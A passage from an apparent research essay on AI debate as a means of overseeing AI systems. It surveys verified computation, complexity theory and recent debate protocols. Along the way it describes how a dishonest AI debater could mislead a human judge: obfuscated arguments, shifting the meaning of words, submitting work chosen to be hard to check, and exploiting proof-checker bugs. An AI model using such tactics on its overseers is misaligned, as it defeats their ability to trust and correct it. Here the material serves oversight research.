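Constants matter for lower bounds too. Maier reports that OpenAI's November proof covers every fixed size and shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Markus Bläser's older bound is about 2.5n². The new bound grows faster, but the old one is stronger for matrices with fewer than about 625 rows. Maier writes that the new result would not change practical computing.

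### Checking a computer's work

Verified computation, a field closely related to debate, once had far larger constants than this, and researchers reduced them. The field aims to let a weak computer check the work of a powerful but untrusted one without repeating it. It uses only one prover, with no opponent to point out mistakes.

Walfish and Blumberg describe how this can work in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. The prover writes down the value of every wire in a circuit, much as Alice does, and then encodes this record as a longer string. The encoding lets the verifier detect an invalid record by checking a few randomly chosen places, so these checks take the place of Bob. According to the PCP theorem, three bits are enough, which is even fewer than 43. But the early constructions were useless in practice. Generating and checking the proofs would have taken thousands of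 years, and storing them would have taken more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

From about 2007, theorists found protocols that required much less work from the prover, and other researchers implemented them. Walfish and Blumberg write that speedups by a factor of a trillion over the naive versions were not uncommon. Their research group re-implemented the leading systems and compared them on multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices. A computer can do this directly in 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, or in 103 milliseconds with full precision. Checking someone else's answer took between 10 and 36 milliseconds, which was faster than computing it directly only if the user needed full precision.

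Most of the systems also had a setup step, and the verifier could make up the time it took only by checking many multiplications. Zaatar and Pinocchio needed thousands of them, Ginger needed 980,000, and TinyRAM, which could handle the widest range of programs, needed 265 million. Producing a proof usually took the prover several orders of magnitude longer than doing the calculation. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys" but expected real applications within a few years.

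Those applications now exist, notably in blockchains. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the most popular approach, the zkVM, which records a program's run as a table with one row for each clock cycle. The prover shows that every row follows from the one before according to the processor's rules. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) tested two popular zkVMs and found that running and proving a program was still at least an order of magnitude slower than running it alone.

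In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues worked on a case even closer to Theorem 1. The theorem in their title concerns a single untrusted prover and a polynomial-time judge who can use random numbers. It states that the prover can convince the judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, with only a tiny chance of error. Theorists had known this for three decades, but nobody used the protocols. Couillard and colleagues attribute this to the standard proof's honest prover, which works through every possible combination of values even when ordinary software could find the answer quickly.

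The prover in the program blic is built on binary decision diagrams, a compact way of representing true-or-false functions that existing solvers already use. The intermediate results of such a solver are what the prover needs to answer the judge's questions. In tests on formulas that alternate "there is" and "for all", the kind that the debate theorem turns into a game, certifying the answers took 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams.

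One set of formulas encodes a domino-placing game. At the largest size, blic solved the problem and proved its answer in 25 seconds, and the judge checked the proof in about one second. The chance that the judge would accept a wrong answer was below one in a billion. An earlier solver, PGBDDQ, took 81 minutes to produce a conventional proof, and its checker took another 86 minutes. Part of that gap is due to PGBDDQ and its checker being written in Python, a slow language.

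The improvement depends on having a better algorithm for the prover. Couillard and colleagues chose benchmarks on which solvers of this type were already practical, and blic still failed to solve 76 of the 172 problems in their main test within ten minutes. Their judge is also a program, and in the largest domino game it exchanged about 132 mebibytes of data with the prover. A person reading 1,000 bits a second without a break would need 13 days to read that much.

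## Are the questions we want answered worst-case questions?

Deciding whether formulas that alternate "there is" and "for all" are true is PSPACE-complete, yet the program blic settled some large ones in seconds and failed on others after ten minutes. PSPACE-completeness describes the difficulty of the hardest formulas of each length, so many others can be easy. Anyone who cites debate's ability to settle PSPACE problems as a practical advantage needs a reason to think that the questions people ask are among the hard ones.

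"Worst-case" can mislead here because theorists apply it to both methods and problems. A method has a worst-case guarantee if it gives the right verdict on every input. Theorem 1 is such a guarantee, provided that the debaters play optimally and the judge is exact. A problem is worst-case hard if every fast algorithm for it fails on some inputs, which may be extremely rare.

A guarantee for every input matters when someone who wants a wrong verdict can choose the question. Suppose a company uses debate to decide whether code from an AI system is safe to run. The system writes the code, so it chooses the input to the debate. If one program in a billion would fool the judge, a method that works on nearly all randomly chosen programs offers little protection against a system that searches for that one. This is why it matters that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a worst-case guarantee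 where an earlier protocol had only an average-case one.

We can infer much less from worst-case hardness about the questions people ask. We can turn any PSPACE-complete problem into a new problem by putting an equally long run of zeros in front of each input. The new answer is "yes" exactly when the first half of the input is all zeros and the second half is a yes-input of the old problem. The new problem is also PSPACE-complete, since adding zeros turns any old question into a new one. But fewer than one in 10^30 random 200-bit inputs begin with 100 zeros, so a program that always prints "no" would almost never be wrong on random inputs of that length.

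### Satisfiability in industry

Satisfiability is the standard example of a hard problem that people solve every day. It is NP-complete, yet *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that modern solvers routinely handle real-world formulas with millions of variables and clauses. Hecher, Fichte and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, describe a breakthrough around 2000 that made solvers orders of magnitude faster.

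These formulas are not typical of satisfiability problems in general, either. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) reports that solvers that helped validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor need exponential time on random formulas. It concludes that industrial formulas come from a small, highly structured subset of satisfiability problems.

An engineer who wants to know whether a chip design can reach a forbidden state within K steps can write the question as a satisfiability formula, which gets longer as K increases. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how the solving time grows with K. They took 766 questions of this kind from a hardware benchmark, generated formulas for every K from 1 to 100, and ran a standard solver with some of its usual optimisations turned off.

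| Best fit for the growth in solving time | Number of questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 43% |
| Polynomial, but faster than linear | 268 | 35% |
| Exponential | 148 | 19% |
| Unclassified | 17 | 2% |

Several popular explanations, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, did not distinguish the linear group from the exponential one. A better predictor was whether the solver could summarize its work on one part of a formula in a few clauses before moving on to the next.

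So knowing that a problem is NP-complete isn't enough for an engineer to tell whether a particular chip will take seconds or centuries to check, or for a debate judge to tell whether a particular question is too hard to answer alone.

However, chip designers do not usually try to defeat the solver. An AI system under supervision might have a reason to submit work that is hard to check, and a good record on ordinary work would then be a poor guide.

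### Average-case complexity

Theorists study hardness on typical inputs separately, in average-case complexity, where each problem comes with a probability distribution over its inputs. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain why even defining an efficient algorithm is difficult in this setting.

The obvious definition calls an algorithm efficient if its average running time is polynomial. Suppose that program A takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2^n. Its average over all 2^n inputs is about n² + 1 steps, which is polynomial. Program B does the same work on a different kind of machine and takes the square of A's time. The one bad input now takes 2^(2n) steps, which adds 2^n to the average, so B's average is exponential. Theorists normally ignore the difference between a running time and its square, but under this definition it affects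 whether an algorithm counts as efficient.

Leonid Levin's definition avoids this. An algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if there are a constant c > 0 and a polynomial p such that the probability that it takes more than T steps on an n-bit input is at most p(n)/T^c. Long runs are acceptable if they are rare enough. Both A and B qualify, with c = 1 for A and c = 1/2 for B.

Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, since a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average as a major open question, and they review results showing that certain kinds of proof cannot establish this. A proof of P ≠ NP might therefore not give cryptographers the hard problems they need. Even a problem that is hard on average is hard only for a particular distribution of inputs, which may be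 very different from the questions a company asks.

It also matters how freely someone can choose the distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a distribution under which any algorithm that solves an NP problem efficiently on average would yield an algorithm that is efficient on every input. They suggest that distributions found in nature should be ones that a fast program could generate. An AI system that picks its own submissions is also a program with limited time, so a guarantee that held for every distribution a fast program could generate would largely cover a hostile system.

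### Knowledge that comes from learning

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that computing power is what will set AI systems apart from people. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that some standard model of a computer, such as a quantum computer, can efficiently simulate any machine anyone could build. If so, no AI system, however advanced, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones.

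Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve an NP-hard problem, but they think it has probably learned something about the proteins that actually occur. They argue that an AI system's advantage is likely to come from knowing facts about the universe that people have not learned, and that research on oversight should therefore centre on learning.

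The argument assumes that NP-hard problems are intractable even for quantum computers, which is widely believed but unproved. If the argument is right, the gap between P and PSPACE is the wrong model of the gap between a judge and an AI system. The argument also raises a difficulty for debate. In the prime-counting game, each dispute ends in a test the judge can do. But a program that has learned from many examples how a certain protein is likely to fold may have no chain of reasoning that ends in such a test, and a laboratory experiment might settle the question faster than any argument.

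### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues also point out that most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters know a set of possible judges but have to find out which one they face. In each round, they receive a question, one debater (the Proposer) gives an answer, the two exchange arguments, and they see the verdict but not the true answer. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

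One of their examples has a special question, e, whose answer is unknown at the start. The judge gives the right verdict on e whatever the debaters say. Every other question is a whole number, and the debaters know that the right answer to each is "no". But the judge has a secret bit for each number, and the Proposer has to guess it. If the guess is correct, the verdict is "no"; otherwise the other debater, the Responder, can choose the verdict.

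Two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They answer "no" to every number and guess the answer to e the first time it comes up. They then learn the right answer from the verdict and can use it in every later round.

Opposing debaters can do much worse. If a new number comes up in every round, the Proposer can only guess the secret bits, and a determined Responder will win half the time on average. No strategy can guarantee the Proposer a better result. A Proposer that guesses at random whenever e comes up, and never learns from the verdicts, has the same guarantee, so it counts as optimal. If every question is e, this Proposer is wrong half the time, however long the game lasts.

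Lechner and colleagues' proof shows something weaker than their summary of it, which is that learning can be impossible for opposing debaters. A Proposer that remembers the verdict on e has the same worst-case guarantee and makes at most one mistake. The problem comes from scoring debaters only on the worst sequence of questions, which gives no credit for doing better on an easier one. Opponents trained on ordinary questions would have good reason to remember the verdict.

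Another of their examples shows why opposition can be useful. There is only one question, and the Proposer has to find both the right answer and the one argument that the Responder cannot overturn. If the Responder agrees with everything, then a quarter of the time the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the wrong argument, keeps winning, and never changes its answer. If the Responder contradicts every answer, the Proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average before it finds the right combination.

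The cooperative version also assumes that both debaters want to find the truth. Overseers cannot take this for granted, which is one reason for making the debaters compete. They cannot easily train for it either, since they do not know the true answers and so have no way to count the mistakes. Lechner and colleagues have shown that a theory of debate should include learning, but their examples are too artificial to show that real debaters should cooperate. (The judge in these examples never errs, and they prove that a few mistaken verdicts can add many more mistakes.)

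### Too long to read

Debate could save the judge time even on questions in P, which is a good reply to the objection that nobody asks PSPACE-hard questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces the oversight problem by noting that AI systems carry out computations so fast and so complex that people cannot inspect all of them. This would be true even if P and PSPACE were the same class.

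Reading a code base of ten million lines once, at five seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year, would take nearly seven years, even though the work grows only in proportion to the number of lines. If one debater says that the code is safe and the other can point to the function that leaks passwords, the judge may need only an afternoon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the judge's work in the same way with cross-examination, in which the judge checks a single gate of a circuit.

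Two real cases arose in mathematics in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes below n can stray from a standard estimate. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 24 years to read at ten pages a day, 250 days a year.

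No debate was needed to establish that this proof was correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. They checked that the formal statement matched the informal one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that the code did not exploit a bug in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly use such bugs to "prove" something false, but adds that no AI result with a Lean certificate has yet needed a retraction. Checking by program is a strong competitor to debate where a program can check every step.

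The other case looks more like debate. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand and without Lean code. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. An expert can usually assess one alleged gap much faster than 940 pages. Among questions in P, debate probably has most to offer on work like this, which is too long to read and which no program can check. Its value there depends on how many hours it saves, which the PSPACE theorem does not estimate.

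### Famous theorems are single questions

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof within a given number of symbols is an NP-complete problem, so these results might seem to disprove Lechner and colleagues' claim about hard problems.

But the Riemann hypothesis is only one input to that problem. Solving the whole problem in polynomial time would mean answering correctly for every statement and every limit. A system could prove a hundred famous theorems and still fail on most statements of the same length. No one knows how close these theorems are to the worst case. Like the chip formulas, they may have a structure that makes them much easier.

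The effort involved varied a lot. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In the same report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. His description fits the view that AI systems succeed through what they have learned, though a great deal of search may also have been necessary.

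A theorem about a whole class of computations is still a single question for the system that proves it. VP ≠ VNP implies that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table like the determinant but without the minus signs. The AI systems that proved the theorem are no better at computing permanents than they were before. Aaronson notes that the best known circuits need about 2^n operations for an n-by-n table, which is about 1.3 × 10^30 when n is 100.

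The new algorithms for 3-SAT come closer to solving a whole class, because they work on every formula. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with discovering its algorithm, which also counts the solutions. But for a million variables, the best bound from the autumn is about 2^224,000 steps if the hidden constant is 1, while ordinary solvers routinely handle industrial formulas of that size. Because the algorithm is now public, a judge can also run it as well as any debater can.

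## What follows if real debaters cannot play optimally?

In the comments on Hubinger's 2020 post about complexity classes, one reader argued that results like Theorem 1 do not cover any debaters that people could build. The argument applies to debate and to several related proposals:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice.
2. Debaters that played optimally would solve problems outside P.
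3. So nobody can build debaters that play optimally.
4. The existing arguments for the safety of debate are about debaters that play optimally.
5. So those arguments do not show that the debaters people build would be safe.

The second step holds if P differs from PSPACE. Suppose polynomial-time programs could play both sides optimally in debates about some PSPACE problem. Running them against each other and then running the judge on the transcript would solve the problem in polynomial time. The problem would therefore be in P, and the judge could solve it without the debate. So when debate lets the judge solve a problem outside P, no polynomial-time programs can play both sides optimally.

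The first step is weaker, because complexity classes don't limit what a machine can do on problems of a fixed size. An ordinary computer can play the prime-counting debate perfectly at 64 bits, but at 256 bits Bob has no practical way to find out which half of Alice's count is wrong. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the kind of question and its size.

Another commenter objected that P in these proofs only stands in for what people can do. On that reading, the first step becomes "nobody can build a machine that solves problems people cannot solve", which is much less plausible. The objection to the first step is fair, but it doesn't make optimal play easier. An AI system could be far better than people at prime counting and still be unable to do the 256-bit count.

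Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal play do not automatically carry over to real models, but did not think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals. It meant that someone had to find guarantees that hold when play is not optimal. Another commenter in the thread thought that proofs about ideal conditions still give some reason to trust a method. For example, some algorithms that learn by trial and error would provably find the best strategy given unlimited data and computation, and the commenter trusted these more than algorithms without such a proof.

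That comparison makes debate look more reliable than it is. In the prime-counting game, a single wrong challenge by Bob reversed the verdict, so a debater can play almost optimally and still lose while defending the truth. The better of two strong Go players usually wins even though neither is perfect, but the judge of a debate needs to know which side was right at the start. That is like needing the player with the better opening position to win every time.

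One might hope that equally matched debaters would be enough, since neither could then outwit the other. Obfuscated arguments show why this hope fails.

### A false step that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. Bob can quickly show that it is not by dividing 2^8632 by 8,633. The remainder would be 1 if 8,633 were prime, but it is a different number. But this test does not reveal any factors of 8,633.

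Alice replies that a composite number of this size must have a divisor between 2 and 92, and she makes 91 statements: 2 does not divide 8,633, 3 does not divide it, and so on up to 92. Only the statement about 89 is false, since 8,633 is 89 × 97. Bob knows from his test that at least one statement is false, but not which one. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 91 chance of picking the false one.

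Here Bob could try all 91. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), use the same trick with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. It has about 10^308 possible divisors, but a computer can still run Bob's test in under a second. Alice doesn't know which of her statements is false either, and she doesn't need to. Her argument takes almost no work to make, while refuting it would require factoring the number. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, but here lying is much easier.

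Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. They found the problem in human debates about physics questions, and they give a general recipe for producing it. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. She can split each assertion the same way, using a new 50% statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and it could be any of them. A judge who checks twenty at random will find it about 2% of the time.

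An honest argument can look just like this. Suppose that all 1,024 steps are true and the conclusion needs all of them. A dishonest opponent can insist that there is a mistake but admit to not knowing where. The judge checks twenty steps and finds nothing wrong, which also happens 98% of the time when the argument is false.

The honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This might work in the RSA case, because the judge can learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find a factor is weak evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano do not think that RSA-2048 would defeat debate in practice. They worry more about the physics arguments, where an expert might only be able to say that a way of setting up the problem feels messy. That feeling may come from having solved hundreds of problems, and a lay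 judge cannot check it.

The proof of Theorem 1 avoids all this by giving Bob unlimited computing power, so he always knows which half to challenge. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the program that checks the evidence may use random numbers and occasionally be wrong. One debater could establish the same conclusions by writing out a whole argument for someone to check, so the back-and-forth that extended debate's reach from NP to PSPACE no longer adds anything.

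The judge can still trust an argument if it is short enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many flaws. Later protocols have used both exceptions.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* relies on cross-examination. Alice writes out her whole computation, predicting what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgement, and Bob names one faulty step. Because the steps are all small and visible, Bob can redo them in order until he finds one that is wrong.

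For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T × log T. If T is a million and the constant factor is 1, that is about 20 million steps. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because no amount of computing power can make a false step true. The protocol also works when human judgement is partly random, and when Alice has to devise a plan herself and then justify it.

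This answers the argument from the comments for the problems the protocol covers, because the honest debater only needs to follow a procedure that a real machine could carry out. But the protocol excludes most of PSPACE. It handles only problems that the debaters can solve in polynomial time, or whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. It also requires a complete argument that a sufficiently patient person could check. If an AI system writes software, for example, it has to explain how and why every part of the code works in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

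A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), explains why such an argument may be too long to write. An AI system may have learned shortcuts during training that have no short explanation, and a version that people could check might be as long as the training data. Suppose the system answers a question in a thousand steps, and each step takes another thousand to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a two-stage debate, Alice would write only 2,000 steps, her own thousand and then the thousand that explain the one Bob challenges. But Bob may know that her answer is wrong without knowing which step is at fault. He then has to ask for every explanation, which makes the debate as long as the full explanation.

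The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can do what her argument implies she can. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch the copy if it bluffs. For this to work in general, Bob must be able to create problems whose solutions he knows and that Alice cannot tell from real ones.

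For some problems, creating a solved example is as hard as solving one from scratch. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, so finding an input whose scrambled value meets a fixed target is one such problem. If the target can vary, Bob can choose the input first and use its scrambled value as the target. Nobody has worked out which of the questions that come up in debates also let him start from the answer.

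### Probabilities instead of refutations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol in which Bob does not need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge's ruling shows how far off Bob was. Alice gains only if she was right about the direction of his error, and she gains more if the error was large.

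Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of them a 99% chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is only one percentage point too low. If she repeats the trick on that sub-claim, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. She earns almost nothing, so Bob wins by being honest about his uncertainty.

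A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it could be any of them, which again gives each a 99% chance of being true. Although his estimate for each sub-claim is only one percentage point too low, he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

The protocol therefore needs Alice to have a stable decomposition. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. In the example, errors of 1% in the sub-claims are enough to make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. When a conclusion rests on a comfortable majority of the evidence, ρ can be 4 or lower.

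An honest Alice can secure a good payoff against any Bob if she has a stable decomposition and can answer every sub-question in it. If she is dishonest, some Bob with somewhat more computing power than hers can keep her average payoff low, even if her arguments are unstable. So when no stable argument exists, the judge will miss a true answer but still won't reward false ones.

The bound on Bob's size grows exponentially with q, the number of sub-claims at each level. It contains a factor of 2^(3q), because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims. This factor is about 134 million for nine sub-claims and about 2.5 × 10^89 for 99. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find one.

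The guarantee against lies also holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may fail on a particular one. It assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then responds to it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The theorem covers debaters that fall slightly short of the optimum, as Hubinger wanted, but the margin is tiny. For ρ = 4, ten levels of debate and a target of at least 95% correct answers, training has to bring both debaters within about 2.4 billionths of their best payoff, where payoffs run from −1 to 1. Alice's decomposition must also be stable, and her sub-answers correct, on all but about 2.4 questions in a billion.

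The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. In a comment on the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems right for any debater whose only honest arguments are long and delicate, since such a debater still loses.

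### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems but makes Bob's job simpler, since he never needs to know which of Alice's answers are false. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers all of them, and the debaters and the judge have agreed in advance how the answers combine. Bob first calculates how much her conclusion depends on a few of the answers. If the result is above a fixed limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using odds he works out from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

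Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of picking a wrong one. If Alice had named only 50, a single wrong one could change the result, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as 1 in 50. With ρ = 4, she has to name at least 66.

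The limit applies to honest debaters too. If exactly 50 papers support the claim, it is true, but Alice cannot establish it with this argument.

When Bob chooses a false sub-claim, he moves down only one level, where Alice splits that claim again. His chance of still being on a false claim after d levels is at least 1 in ρ^d, so he needs around ρ^d runs of the debate to catch her. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is 4^10, or about a million runs. Bob would catch a lie about 63% of the time with a million runs and 99% of the time with 4.8 million. A full search would have to check 99^10 claims at the bottom level, or about 9 × 10^19.

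These figures depend heavily on Alice's margin. The following table assumes that she has the same margin at all ten levels.

| Papers Alice names, out of 99 | False ones, at minimum, if she is lying | Bob's chance at each level | Runs needed for ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | about 930 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | about 13,000 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | about 780,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | about 4.2 billion |
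| 50 | 1 | 2% | about 10^17 |

As the protocol is written, the judge does part of this work, because every run ends with a ruling on one sub-claim. At one minute per ruling, a million rulings would take a person more than eight 2,000-hour working years. But the model also gives Bob access to human judgement, which in practice means that he predicts what the judge would say. He could then search on his own and bring the judge only a sub-claim that he expects to win. Most of the work would then be the debaters' computation. Alice gives 99 answers at each of ten levels, so a million runs would take about a billion answers, unless she can reuse some of them. This arrangement takes much less of the judge's time, but it works only if Bob predicts the judge well.

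No protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better, and the bound counts both Bob's and the judge's consultations of that judgement. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human ruling, but Alice would have to write out all 9 × 10^19 claims.

In exchange, the guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This helps training, because Bob can follow the same procedure against every Alice instead of adapting to each one. But Bob is rarely rewarded for following it. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, he may catch a given lie only once in a million debates.

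### Which problems are left

These last two protocols do not help with the debates in the proof of Theorem 1. In the midpoint debate, an error in either half makes Alice's whole account of a program's run false, so ρ is 2, the number of sub-claims. If Bob cannot tell which half is wrong, a dispute with a thousand halvings takes around 2^1000 runs, as many as there are steps in the computation. Prime counting has the same structure. With 64 halvings, Bob would need about 1.8 × 10^19 runs, so he might as well test every number.

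A stable decomposition saves work only if ρ is well below the number of sub-claims, which requires some redundancy in the evidence. Many claims about safety have no such redundancy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract with 300 clauses is safe to sign only if all 300 are acceptable, so ρ is 300. Doubly-efficient debate works well here because Bob can read every clause, but it stops working when the document, or the reasoning behind it, is too long for the debaters to write out and check.

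None of the three protocols can handle an argument that is too long to write out and that fails if any single step is wrong. Long mathematical proofs are often like this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests leaving mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for looser, empirical ones. A security claim about a very large program may also depend on every part of the program, and such claims often have no formal statement for a proof checker to verify.

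For debaters with limited computing power, the proven claim is therefore much narrower than "debate can settle every problem in PSPACE". It covers problems for which an AI system can write out a complete argument that people could check. It also covers problems that the system can split, level after level, into questions it can answer, as long as a few wrong answers would not change the result and there are few enough levels to keep ρ^d manageable. Nobody has yet characterised which problems can be split this way, so it is unclear how many of the questions overseers want to ask are among them.

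## What becomes of the theorem when claims are in ordinary language?

Theorem 1 covers questions such as whether there are exactly K primes below x. Most questions people want to ask AI systems are in ordinary language, and so are the instructions to a human judge. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In the proof, they replace this judge with an algorithm that returns one bit.

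The proof requires that every claim in the debate has an exact truth value and keeps the same meaning throughout. It also requires a way to split claims into steps so that every false claim has at least one false step.

### "This research plan is safe"

Suppose an AI system has written a plan to engineer a soil bacterium that digests plastic, and a laboratory wants to know whether the plan is safe. The bacterium has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and if it escaped, it would probably die out within a month. Some careful reviewers would call this safe and others would not, and more facts about the bacterium might not change their minds.

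The laboratory could define "safe" as a chance of escape below 1 in 100,000. The debate would then be about the defined claim, and someone would have to decide whether that is the claim the laboratory cares about. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) limits its model of human review to statements that are definitely true or false. One example is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which an organiser can check against lists of speakers and rooms. The claim that it is a good schedule would fall outside the model.

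Words can also change meaning during a debate. Alice might argue that the bacterium cannot survive outside the laboratory, and that a bacterium that cannot survive there can do no harm there. If Bob challenges the first statement, she says "survive" means reproducing for years. If he challenges the second, she says it means staying alive for even a minute. Each meaning makes one of her statements true, but neither makes both true.

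The same trick would work in prime counting if the judge's algorithm did not fix the endpoints of every range. There are four primes up to 10. Alice claims five, with three "between 0 and 5" (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7). She can defend her count for whichever range Bob challenges, because she has counted 5 in both.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* credits Barnes and Christiano with a remedy based on cross-examination. Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and the copy doesn't know which range he plans to challenge. Alice then has to stick to one meaning or risk being caught in a contradiction. This should work well for "between", but it is less clear that it works for "safe", because two copies of an honest debater could give different answers about an unsettled borderline case.

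Splitting the claim into steps is also difficult. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes an AI agent that carries out a social science project. One unstated requirement is that the agent should not calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analyse only the most surprising one. If it tests 200 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold for an effect that does not exist, about ten will seem to show the effect. Every calculation in its paper could be right and the conclusion still wrong. Bob would have no false step to point to unless the debaters had to include one about how the agent chose its results. Similarly, the case for the bacterium might rest on 500 observations that are all true but together provide too little evidence.

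People may also disagree about the standard, and so give opposite verdicts even when they agree on all the facts. One reviewer compares the bacterium's risks with the harm that plastic already does in the soil, while another wants the laboratory to rule out every known route to harm.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorists handle these difficulties by assigning them to an oracle, a black box whose workings they don't model. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a task consists of natural-language instructions and an oracle that answers yes or no to any question. The oracle represents human judgement and can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. For the bacterium, the instructions might be to list every procedure in the plan, ask of each "Would a biosafety officer approve this?", and conclude that the plan is safe if every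 answer is yes.

The proof requires every question to have an exact answer, and the theory meets this requirement by defining the answer as whatever the person replies. The same question always gets the same reply (or, in a more realistic version, a random reply with fixed odds), and the instructions specify how to combine the replies. The whole procedure therefore has a definite output for every plan, even though nobody can write down how the person arrives at a reply.

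The debaters can consult the oracle as well, by predicting what a person would say, while the judge asks real people.

### Why one prover is not enough

The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that one untrusted prover can replace the two debaters. Couillard and colleagues put the theorem into practice in a program called blic. The theorem's proof turns logic into algebra by replacing "x and y" with xy, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the right truth values when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers, such as x = 5 and y = 7.

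Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four possible assignments. The judge can check this without trying all four:

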